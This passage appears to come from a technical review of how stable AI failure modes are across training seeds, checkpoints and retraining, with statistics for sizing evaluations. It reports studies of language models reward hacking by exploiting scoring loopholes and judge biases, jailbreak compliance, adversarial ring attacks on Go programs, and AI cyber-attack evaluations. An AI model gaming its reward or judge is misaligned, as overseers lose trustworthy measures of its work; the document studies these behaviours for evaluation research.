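| Chang and colleagues, post-training | Order of post-training examples | Pretrained model | Frequency of compliance; case stability |
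| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained model and dataset | Frequency of harmful answers |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning seed | Starting model and reward | Share stability with two categories |
| Sahu and Pandey | Training seed, batch of data | Pretrained agent | Persistence of one failure at a time |

Models that start from the same pretrained model do not always fail in similar ways. They mostly did in the jailbreak study, but the BERT copies and the web agents also shared their pretrained weights and still differed widely. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT by Zhong and colleagues that found the reverse of their own result: a new fine-tuning seed changed more of a model's answers than a new pretraining seed did.

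One possible explanation is how directly the later stage of training addresses the behaviour under test. The safety data for the 150 models included examples of refusing jailbreaks, so reordering the data probably couldn't change the outcome much. BERT's fine-tuning data can't have penalized the word-overlap shortcut much, since copies that always used it scored as well on ordinary pairs as copies that often avoided it. Each copy of BERT also received a new, randomly initialized layer, while the jailbreak study kept all the pretrained weights.

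Direct training is not always enough. Every run of the web agent received examples of the correct click, yet some barely learned it, while every run learned to stop after placing an order. One explanation from Sahu and Pandey is that a click requires a precise position on the screen, whereas stopping is always the same action. This fits better than their other suggestion, that some runs fail because the original agent almost never makes the correct click and the behaviour has to develop from nearly nothing. By their own measurements, the original agent was even less likely to stop after placing an order.

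None of these comparisons tests inventory stability thoroughly, because the researchers chose the failures to count before they compared the runs. Broad categories such as "too slow" and "wrong" will appear in almost any set of programs. If one of the 150 models had developed a new kind of harmful behaviour, a judge that only distinguishes refusal from compliance could not have told that behaviour apart from other kinds.

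## Checkpoints taken from one training run

Most of the studies so far compared the final weights of each run, but the developers could have stopped training earlier or later. A policy can change during a run in two ways. In slow *development*, it acquires skills over thousands of updates, and one kind of failure may replace another. In fast *fluctuation*, neighbouring checkpoints with about the same score can behave differently. A failure that belongs to a stage of development may appear in other runs when they reach the same stage, while one that comes from fluctuation may be gone after the next update.

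### How many decisions one update changes

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often agents' preferred actions changed as they learned 15 Atari games. Like Dash's grid-world agents, these agents normally take the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. A single learning update changed the greedy action in an average of about 9% of states sampled from the agents' stored experience for one agent design, and 6% for another. The first design makes about ten million updates, so the greedy action in an average state changes around a million times during training.

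Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the correct answer was about one.

Much of this *policy churn* doesn't improve the agent. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update. Churn persisted when the researchers continued training on data from a fixed policy, but it dropped dramatically when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. They attributed churn to noisy updates, which can affect a deep network's choices in every state, including those that played no part in the update. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that churn can compound through a "chain effect", in which changes in the value estimates and changes in the policy drive each other.

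Scores can stay level despite these changes because many choices hardly matter, such as whether to go up and then left or left and then up. Failure categories may be more sensitive. In the eight-square corridor used earlier to explain Dash's regimes, changing the greedy move on one square turned a competitor-dominated failure into a fragmented one without changing the success rate. If each update changed 5% of the greedy moves on an 8 × 8 grid, it would change the move on about three squares. However, Schaul and colleagues measured churn in states from training, so the rate in unfamiliar states could be different. They also studied only agents that choose actions by estimated value, apart from one preliminary result suggesting that churn may be high in some other designs.

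### One update away from a fall

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, tested how a single update changes a policy's return, the total reward it collects in an episode. They trained simulated robots to walk and run with three algorithms, including the one used for the original CoinRun agent, and saved 600 policies from 60 runs. From each saved policy, they made 1,000 new ones by applying a single update with different data each time, and ran every new policy for up to 1,000 time steps. The policies and the simulator were deterministic, so only the update could cause a difference in return.

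For some policies, up to roughly 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Rahn and colleagues call the surroundings of such a policy a *noisy neighbourhood*. Policies with the same average return differed widely in how often updates caused these drops. One hopping robot had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update, while another with a similar return hopped upright and stayed stable.

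The researchers paired successful and failing versions of the same policy to see what the bad outcomes looked like. Both versions usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. For the two-legged walker, the misstep ended the episode. The simulated cheetah's episodes continue after a misstep, so it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. An evaluator might call the walker's failure a fall and the cheetah's a loss of direction, even though a misstep caused both. The environment's rule for ending an episode therefore helps determine the failure category.

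These are failures of skill under ordinary conditions, so they don't show whether an update can also change an agent's target. But they complicate any comparison between seeds. Suppose two runs each end in a noisy neighbourhood where one update in ten produces a bad policy. There is then a 19% chance that at least one of the final checkpoints is bad, and an evaluator could easily attribute the failure to the seed. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints from each run would reveal the mistake.

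How well a policy tolerates changes to its weights depends partly on the training method. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) adds random noise to the weights of a policy that has solved its task and measures how much noise makes half of 64 altered copies fail. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which learn by trying random changes to the weights, tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as those trained with proximal policy optimization, depending on the definition of failure.

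### Failures that appear during training

The most detailed evidence on how failures develop during training concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models to write programs in environments with known loopholes. They completed 325 runs under 33 recipes and classified the attempts at each training step as correct, hacking or other. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

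A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset, the step at which hacking takes over, any sooner. The onset varied between recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe. For eight recipes with ten seeds each, Deng and colleagues repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. The average error was 23.5%, or about 24 steps if the typical onset is step 100.

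This makes stability between runs depend on when training stops. Suppose that in ten runs of one recipe, the share of attempts in which the agent hacks jumps from 5% to 95%, at step 90 in five runs and at step 120 in the other five.

| Checkpoint | Hacking in runs 1–5 | Hacking in runs 6–10 | Between-run correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 60 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Step 100 | 95% | 5% | 0.81 |
| Step 150 | 95% | 95% | 0 |

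All ten runs develop in the same way, some a little later than others. Comparing the runs at several steps would show this, but an evaluator who tested only step 100 would conclude that the seed largely determines whether the model hacks.

Developers can also change when hacking begins by changing the training recipe. Deng and colleagues found that presenting problems in order from easy to hard made hacking worse, and that sampling more attempts per problem made it start sooner. They also used their simulator to choose the order of the problems, and found schedules that allowed training to run 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

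Different hacks can also appear at different times. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on scores from a language-model judge, with one known bias added to the judge per run. On a dataset of instructions, the model began to exploit the judge's preference for certain words at step 116, for a certain format at step 301, and for self-praising answers at step 478. In two of the eight combinations of dataset and bias, the model never exploited the bias during training.

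Wang and colleagues link the timing to what happened in the first 60 steps. Biases that the model discovered early tended to favour habits that already accompanied good answers, so training reinforced those habits along with the good answers. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on six cases with one reported onset each, so another seed could change the order. Still, a failure missing from one run's inventory may not have appeared yet. If a judge had all three biases, evaluators who tested the model at steps 200 and 500 might well list different failures.

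The mix of failures can shift even when the success rate barely changes. *Correctness vs Efficiency*, which found stable final failure shares across seeds, also tested checkpoints throughout training. As training continued, the checkpoints followed the same trade-off between producing programs that were too slow and producing wrong ones. Averaging the weights of a model trained with a loose reward and one trained with a strict reward gave other points on this trade-off without further training. The averaged models had a mix of failures between those of the two original models and solved about as many problems.

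Some unwanted behaviour develops alongside a skill. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes and 154 checkpoints per run. Between about steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, the models started to learn grammatical gender agreement and suddenly developed a strong preference for male words on a simple test of gender bias. Bias scores varied a lot between seeds, but the researchers attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models.

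There is much less evidence for simulated agents that pursue wrong goals. Brown and Young modelled how preferences change with training, drawing on theories of associative learning from psychology, and Elliott and colleagues observed distinct stages of learning. Neither study shows how the shares of shortcut failures and losses of direction change between checkpoints. The reward-hacking studies come closest, but they measure behaviour during training, not under distribution shift.

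### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

Developers often keep the last checkpoint or the one with the best score. A checkpoint that scores well can still behave badly under distribution shift. For example, Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents were the best-scoring checkpoints of their runs, but they tended to ignore the coin when it was moved.

The proof in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* helps explain why. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training mazes, ignoring it lowers a mouse's average score by at most one percentage point. Suppose a developer tests each checkpoint on 100 mazes with the same mix of cheese positions and the success rates are around 95%. The standard error of each rate is about two points, so a checkpoint that ignores the cheese could easily score higher than one that looks for it. Testing on several thousand mazes would reduce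 the noise enough to detect the difference. But if the cheese were always in the corner, testing on more of these mazes would not reveal which checkpoints ignore it.

Validation error on held-out demonstrations has a similar weakness. It did not reveal which of Cowling's SmolVLA seeds tended to freeze. That comparison was between the final checkpoints of different runs, but a developer who used validation error to choose among checkpoints of one run could also miss freezing.

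Picking the highest score also makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and a developer tests each one 20 times, the best will typically score about 67%. The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes before reporting how often it fails.

Rahn and colleagues advise against simply deploying the policy from the end of a run. They propose moving an existing policy out of a noisy neighbourhood by checking each update before accepting it. Their program estimates the range of results the policy might produce after one further update, and rejects the update if it makes the worst of those results noticeably worse. After only 40 updates, this method had reduced the frequency of sudden failures more than ordinary training had. They suggest that such policies may also cope better with disturbances in deployment,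 but their experiment measured only robustness to changes in the weights.

A developer who cares about shortcuts can instead select checkpoints on levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior, then use other levels of that kind for the final test. The selection rule is then part of the training procedure. If developers always discard the checkpoints that most often run past the coin, a taxonomy based on unselected checkpoints will overstate how often their agents do so.

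### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for two checkpoints of one commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI tested both on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint finished all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

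Both checkpoints ran in the same simulation and could use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Neither post states whether the surrounding software that let the model act was the same. AISI doesn't describe the training between the two checkpoints, so Anthropic may have changed more than the length of training.

*Fisher's exact test* shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If someone dealt these 20 results at random into two groups of ten, the probability of exactly three successes in the first group would be

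C(9,3) × C(11,7) / C(20,10) = 84 × 330 / 184,756 ≈ 0.15

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the probabilities of splits with fewer than three successes in the first group gives 0.185. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to p ≈ 0.37, so chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in over a third of such comparisons.

A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", provides more evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports 0 of 10 for every other model. If those models include the earlier checkpoint, the difference on this simulation alone gives p ≈ 0.21, and an exact test combining both simulations gives p ≈ 0.07. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but 40 attempts are not quite enough to rule out chance.

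These success counts don't show whether the two checkpoints failed in different ways. AISI reported that the earlier one completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones". In "Cooling Tower" it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so that result reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Recording where every attempt by both checkpoints stopped would allow a comparison of their failure categories.

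Epoch AI describes the confusion that can follow when people don't specify which checkpoint they mean. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, relying partly on results from an earlier checkpoint. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

### Why ten checkpoints are not ten runs

Saving ten checkpoints from one run takes much less compute than training ten policies, but those checkpoints share their initial weights and much of their training history. To test how closely such policies are related, Rahn and colleagues followed straight lines between their weights, as Kwok and colleagues did with image-recognition networks. The return almost never collapsed along the line between two policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them, but lines between policies from different runs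 often crossed large regions of very low return. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specializes in its own family of behaviours. This resembles the separate basins that Kwok and colleagues found.

PolyPythias shows a similar pattern in answers to multiple-choice questions. Agreement between two seeds, measured by Cohen's κ, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Agreement between a checkpoint and the final model of its own run was also about 0.5 at step 10,000, but then kept rising. Some rise was inevitable, since the last checkpoint must agree perfectly with itself. But over more than 130,000 steps, each run moved closer to its own final answers while different runs got no closer to each other. The early peak may reflect a stage at which all the models rely on simple word frequencies. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that earlier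 work found such a stage.

Suppose the share of failures that are shortcuts has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs, as in the mixed recipe described earlier, and of 10 points between checkpoints within a run. An evaluator wants to estimate the recipe's average share and tests each policy on enough episodes to measure that policy's share precisely.

| Policies tested | Typical error in the recipe's average |
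|---|---|
| One checkpoint from one run | 22 points |
| Ten checkpoints from one run | 20 points |
| One checkpoint from each of ten runs | 7 points |

The nine extra checkpoints barely help, because all ten share whatever is unusual about their run. The calculation slightly overstates even this small benefit, because it assumes that the fluctuations are independent, whereas neighbouring checkpoints often deviate in the same direction.

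Researchers can use extra checkpoints to look for early signs of later failures and to provide a baseline for judging differences between seeds. If the shortcut share varies by 10 points between neighbouring checkpoints of each run, a 10-point difference between the final policies of two runs is no evidence that the seed changed how the agent fails.

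## Whether failures found in one policy recur in others

A rare failure may never appear when an evaluator runs each policy on a fixed set of cases. A simulated humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 episodes, whichever seed produced it. The evaluator can instead search for situations in which one policy fails, then run other policies in the same situations. This *transfer test* measures case stability. A retrained policy should fail in the same way in those situations if the situation and the recipe together determine the failure, but should mostly succeed if the particular weights determine it.

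### Controls for difficulty

Suppose a search finds 100 mazes in which policy 1 fails. The evaluator runs three policies on these mazes and on 100 random ones.

| Policy | Failures on the 100 found mazes | Failures on 100 random mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, tested again | 80 | 5 |
| Policy 2, same recipe with a new seed | 60 | 5 |
| Policy 3, a different recipe | 55 | 5 |

Policy 1 passes 20 of the mazes on its second attempt because the search kept some that it had failed only through bad luck. Policy 2 fails 12 times as often on these mazes as on random ones, and policy 3 fails nearly as often as policy 2, so most of the mazes are probably hard for any agent of similar ability. If policy 3 had failed in only 10, the recipe would be the better explanation for the failures.

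The control policy has to do about as well as the others on random mazes, since a weaker one would fail more often everywhere. A person or a path-planning program should also attempt the mazes that were found, because we can learn nothing about the policies from a maze that nobody can finish in time.

The evaluator also needs to compare categories. Suppose policy 2 fails in 60 mazes where policy 1 ran to the wrong place, but in 30 of them it freezes instead. Then only 30 of the 60 failures recurred in the same category. A search on policy 1 can't find failures that only policy 2 has, so the evaluator should also search for failures on policy 2 and run policy 1 on those mazes.

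### Simple mazes that defeat capable agents

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, studied agents that navigate computer-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. On average the agents matched human performance. The researchers then optimized the structure of the mazes to make the agents fail, searching for those with the lowest expected reward. DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* describes this kind of search as derivative-free, which means it needs only the agent's reward in each maze, not the network's internal calculations.

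The search found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal. Other agents, including some with significantly different architectures, also failed in these mazes.

General difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because the mazes were simple enough that a person would presumably have found the goal. A gap in the training mazes is more plausible. A generator may rarely produce some simple layouts, so every agent trained on it would lack practice on them. In that case the failure comes from the training environment, which is part of the recipe, and adding such layouts should remove it from all the agents.

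Two networks with different architectures can't share initial weights, so these failures recurred despite a larger change than a new seed. Many of them would probably recur after retraining too. But failures can carry over between some agents and not others, so an evaluator still needs the transfer rate for each pair of agents.

### Learning where to search from weaker agents

A search for an agent's failures needs some examples to learn from, and a reliable agent provides very few. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by learning from the agent's failures earlier in its training. They studied a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell while trying to stand.

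1. During training, record the starting conditions of each episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. The starting conditions are the shape of the track for the car and the position of the joints for the humanoid.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many random starting conditions, run the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails.

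They compared this with random testing and with replaying the exact starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, across five agents per task.

| Task | Random starts | Replayed failures | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No failures found | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

The saving in time is smaller because the predictor also needs training. For the humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours on average to find a failure, while the predictor took 70 minutes to train and then about 6 minutes to find one.

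Replaying old failures was much less effective than predicting new ones. For one of the five humanoids, none of the old starting conditions caused another fall. Fewer than 20 of the car's training tracks could also occur in the test, and the car crashed on none of them. Uesato and colleagues explain that an agent can learn to handle the particular cases it trained on without losing the general weakness. A policy trained with a new seed would not have practised on the same cases, so old failures might recur more often in it than in a later checkpoint of the original run.

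### When earlier failures mislead the search

The predictor is useful only if earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula for the probability of failure:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x, and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. Suppose an early humanoid falls in 20% of hard starts and 2% of easy ones, and the final humanoid falls one-thousandth as often in both, or 0.02% and 0.002% of the time. A few hundred episodes with the early agent are enough to learn which starts are hard, and that ranking also holds for the final agent. The predictor can therefore direct the search without an estimate of the final failure rate.

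Real agents follow this formula only approximately. Testing how well the predictor estimates the overall failure rate gives a better idea of how closely they follow it. The evaluator tests risky starts more often than they normally occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. To come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the method needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000.

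These savings are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every common type of failure. If the predictor had rated a common type as safe, the estimates would have varied widely. Most of the final agents' failures therefore seem to have resembled earlier ones, though a rare type could have gone unnoticed.

The assumption that failures recur across policies is wrong when a new kind of failure replaces the old one. An early CoinRun agent might die mostly at difficult obstacles, while the final agent clears them and runs past the coin. An evaluator using a predictor trained on the early deaths would test levels with difficult obstacles, although the position of the coin now matters more. The assumption could fail even between neighbouring checkpoints because of the noisy neighbourhoods that Rahn and colleagues found. As a safeguard, Uesato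 and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the directed search, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

Each predictor was trained on data from the agent's own training, so the faster search is evidence that failures stay similar within a run. To test this across seeds, an evaluator could train the predictor on one run's early failures and use it to search for failures in another run's final agent. If it still found them quickly, the predictor would describe failures tied to the training method, not only to one run.

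### One weakness in many Go programs

The most detailed evidence on whether a failure recurs in other policies comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It also searches ahead before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

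Amateurs beat the adversary, so these positions are not hard for every player. A transfer test needs this control, and with it even a few wins against another superhuman program are informative. The next table compares the original adversary with attacks adapted to the new opponent, either by people or through further training.

| Opponent | Original adversary | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Won 6.1% of games | A human expert won at 100,000 visits |
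| ELF OpenGo | Won 3.5% of games | Other people have won |
| Transformer-based program | Won 2.5% at 512 visits | Won 78% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo retrained against the attack, May 2023 | Won 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | Won 47% at 4,096 visits |

The original adversary's low win rates understate how much the programs have in common. It plans by using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so it constantly mispredicts the moves of another program. The human expert, one of the researchers, learned the strategy from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. In the last two rows, the adapted attacks did far better even though their opponents searched much further ahead.

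Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the transformer-based program, which uses a vision transformer, for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo and similar programs instead use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that these networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. The transformer-based program had the same weakness, so convolution is not necessary for the failure.

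Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the failure. A program that always meets an opponent with its own strengths and blind spots may never learn that its rings are vulnerable. If so, a broad family of training recipes would share the failure. The researchers can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning, but testing programs that trained against a varied population of opponents would help show whether self-play is responsible.

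### What retraining against the attack changed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. This stopped the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo, which had at least twice as much of this defensive training. Their ring attacks won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

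They also tried a more thorough defence, with nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against the last KataGo at 65,536 visits. Every adversary used a ring, though its size, its position and the stones inside it varied. People find these differences minor, but KataGo's defence did not carry over reliably from one variation to the next.

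In transfer tests, new adversaries usually beat old versions of KataGo, but old adversaries lost to new versions. An evaluator who replayed only the old attacks would have concluded that the training had fixed the weakness.

An adversary that already uses rings would be expected to find another ring when it trains further, so Tseng and colleagues started two attacks from an early version that had not yet learned to use them. One of these still learned a ring attack and won 81% of games against the last KataGo from the nine rounds at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make the weakness harder to exploit.

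The other attack, against the December 2023 version, exposed a new failure. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Different checkpoints of KataGo also had different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the strongest network also worked well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack on that early checkpoint didn't work well against either later network. That attack came from an adversary with less training, which may explain part of the difference.

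### The same kind of failure in different situations

In both the humanoid and the Go experiments, the kind of failure carried over better than the exact situation. The final humanoids rarely fell from the old starting positions but did fall from similar ones, and retrained KataGo lost to new rings after it had learned to handle the old ones. However, the final humanoids and retrained KataGo had practised on the old cases or similar ones, which made exact repeats less likely. The other Go programs differed from KataGo in more than their seeds.

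The most effective prompts in the jailbreak study transferred well between retrained language models, which had not been trained on one another's failures. One reason may be that the prompts came from a shared collection. A long search against one policy may instead find situations that exploit its peculiarities, and these are less likely to make another policy fail.

An evaluator who retrains a CoinRun agent should therefore replay the old failures on the new agent, then search it for failures with the same effort as the original search. If the replay finds few failures but the search finds the same category as quickly as before, retraining has changed which levels the agent fails on without removing the weakness. If the search finds only other categories, the original one may have been specific to the first policy, though a longer search could still find it.

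## How many runs to test and how to report them

An evaluator who retrains an agent to check whether its failure categories are stable has to decide how many training runs to do. Deep reinforcement learning researchers have long faced this question when comparing scores, and most of what they learned also applies to failure categories.

### When five seeds mislead

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to control a simulated running cheetah, changing only the seed between runs. They split the agents into two groups of five and averaged the scores in each group. The averages looked like results from two different algorithms, and a statistical test found the difference significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so we should expect some very uneven splits. The example therefore shows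 that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew the two groups at random from 42 runs. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so about 10% of the time. The rate for a t-test was slightly above 5%.

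A test with too few runs has low *power*, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm that scored about 3,500 and 4,900. They calculated that a test would have a 51% chance of missing a gap that large with five runs of each variant, and a 19% chance with ten.

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level:

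runs per recipe ≈ 16 × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to be detected. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, calculates the number of runs needed when σ is 5 percentage points. It takes 16 runs per recipe to detect a 5-point gain, 44 to detect a 3-point gain, and about 99 to detect a 2-point gain.

Failure shares can vary more than that. In the mixed recipe described earlier, σ is 20 points. To show that a fix has cut the share of shortcut failures by 20 points, developers would need about 16 runs each of the old and new recipes. For a 10-point cut, they would need more than 60 of each.

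The formula also needs a good estimate of σ, and a few runs tend to give one that is too low. Colas and colleagues give an example in which an unlucky estimate from five runs would lead researchers to plan 7 runs when they need 17, and they recommend estimating σ from at least 20. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows the same problem in practice. Every algorithm was trained with 20 seeds, and in two of eight environments the confidence interval was narrower after three seeds than after all 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

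With one run per recipe, even the direction of a change is unreliable. Sahu and Pandey measured a spread of about 30 points in their web agents and calculated how it would affect comparisons when the real improvement is the size that other papers report. A real gain of 7.7 points would look like a loss in 33–44% of single-run comparisons, and a real gain of 20 points would look like a loss in 25–34%.

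### Averages that leave out the worst runs

Few laboratories can afford 50 runs of a large model, so some researchers have looked for better ways to report a small number. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They found that the usual summary, a median over games, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, although papers typically used three to ten. They recommend three tools:

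- An *interval estimate* gives a range of plausible values for the average instead of a single number.
- The *interquartile mean* discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so a few extreme results can't dominate it.
- A *performance profile* plots, for every possible score, the fraction of results above it.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice for failure categories because the runs it discards may be the dangerous ones. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, to cross a grid beside a cliff. Some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a small subset learned to jump straight off the cliff every time. An interquartile mean would probably have removed both groups. Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean more useful for combining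 results from many environments, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible.

They also show how easily a small sample misses such agents. On another simple task, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. A sample of ten would include none of these runs about 60% of the time, and researchers would then overestimate average performance and underestimate the spread.

A mean with a standard deviation can also mislead. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the sets of scores were compatible with a normal distribution. On a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs failed, with scores near zero, which fell outside the range of one standard deviation either side of the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range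 from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs.

Patterson and colleagues also warn against using a confidence interval to describe how much runs differ. The width of a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero as researchers add runs, even if the runs differ greatly. They recommend a *tolerance interval*, which is a range that should contain a chosen fraction of all the agents a recipe would produce. For example, an evaluator might report the range from the lowest to the highest shortcut share among the tested policies. The evaluator would need 46 runs to be 95% confident that this range covers at least 90% of future policies. With ten runs, the evaluator could be 95% confident of covering only about 60%.

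The performance profile works well for categories if each run counts as one result. The evaluator plots the fraction of policies whose share of shortcut failures exceeds each threshold from zero to 100%. In Recipe A, shortcuts account for half of every policy's failures, so the line drops from 100% to zero at a threshold of 50%. In Recipe B, half the policies have only shortcut failures and the other half have none, so the line stays flat at 50%.

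### How much one more episode is worth

For claims about a recipe, the unit of evidence is the run. Episodes from the same run share a policy, so each one partly repeats what the others have already revealed. With m episodes per run, the variance of a category's overall rate is larger than it would be for independent episodes by a factor that statisticians call the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

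Suppose an evaluator tests five runs with 200 episodes each and the between-run correlation ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so the 1,000 episodes carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. More episodes per run would barely help, because each run can carry at most as much information as 1/ρ independent episodes, here about 3.3.

This limit matters even when ρ is tiny. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, ρ was only about 0.005 for models trained on the same dataset. Each model gave more than 64,000 responses, but one model's responses estimate the average compliance rate of such models no more precisely than about 200 independent responses would.

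Ignoring the design effect makes an interval far too narrow. Sahu and Pandey found that their agents clicked the remote-work filter at 53% of screenshots on average, with a 95% interval of 44% to 63%. To get this interval, they pooled 21 screenshots from each of five agents and resampled the 105 results. With a ρ of about 0.49, those results carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Resampling the five agents as whole units gives an interval of roughly 21% to 82%. This wider interval is closer to the uncertainty about the recipe, although the narrow one is reasonable for those five agents.

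Some recent papers handle this well. *Why2Speak* (2026) treats training runs as the unit when it compares reward functions, so a large test set can't make up for having few runs. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) warns that its intervals cover only variation among test items within a run, not the large differences between runs. One of its scores was 0.28 with one seed and 0.58 with the other. It therefore relies more on whether an effect had the same direction in all four of its runs. This is still limited evidence, because four runs would all favour a particular direction by chance one time in 16.

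### The chance of missing a category

An inventory of failure categories is complete only if each category appears in at least one tested run. If a fraction q of runs show a category, the probability that none of n runs shows it is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Runs that show the category | Chance that five runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3% | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 33% | 14 |
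| 1 in 10 | 59% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 59 |
| 1 in 512 | 99% | about 1,530 |

The last row uses the rate of the white-gem agent, which was 1 in 512 maze agents. No one will retrain a large model 1,530 times to look for something so rare, so an evaluator should state how common a category must be for the sample to be large enough to find it. For example, ten runs could miss a category that appears in up to about a quarter of runs.

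The table assumes that an evaluator notices every category a run has. Suppose one run in five has a category, but it makes up only 2% of that run's failures and the evaluator examines 50 failures per run. The evaluator would then miss it in 36% of the runs that have it, and would need 23 runs instead of 14.

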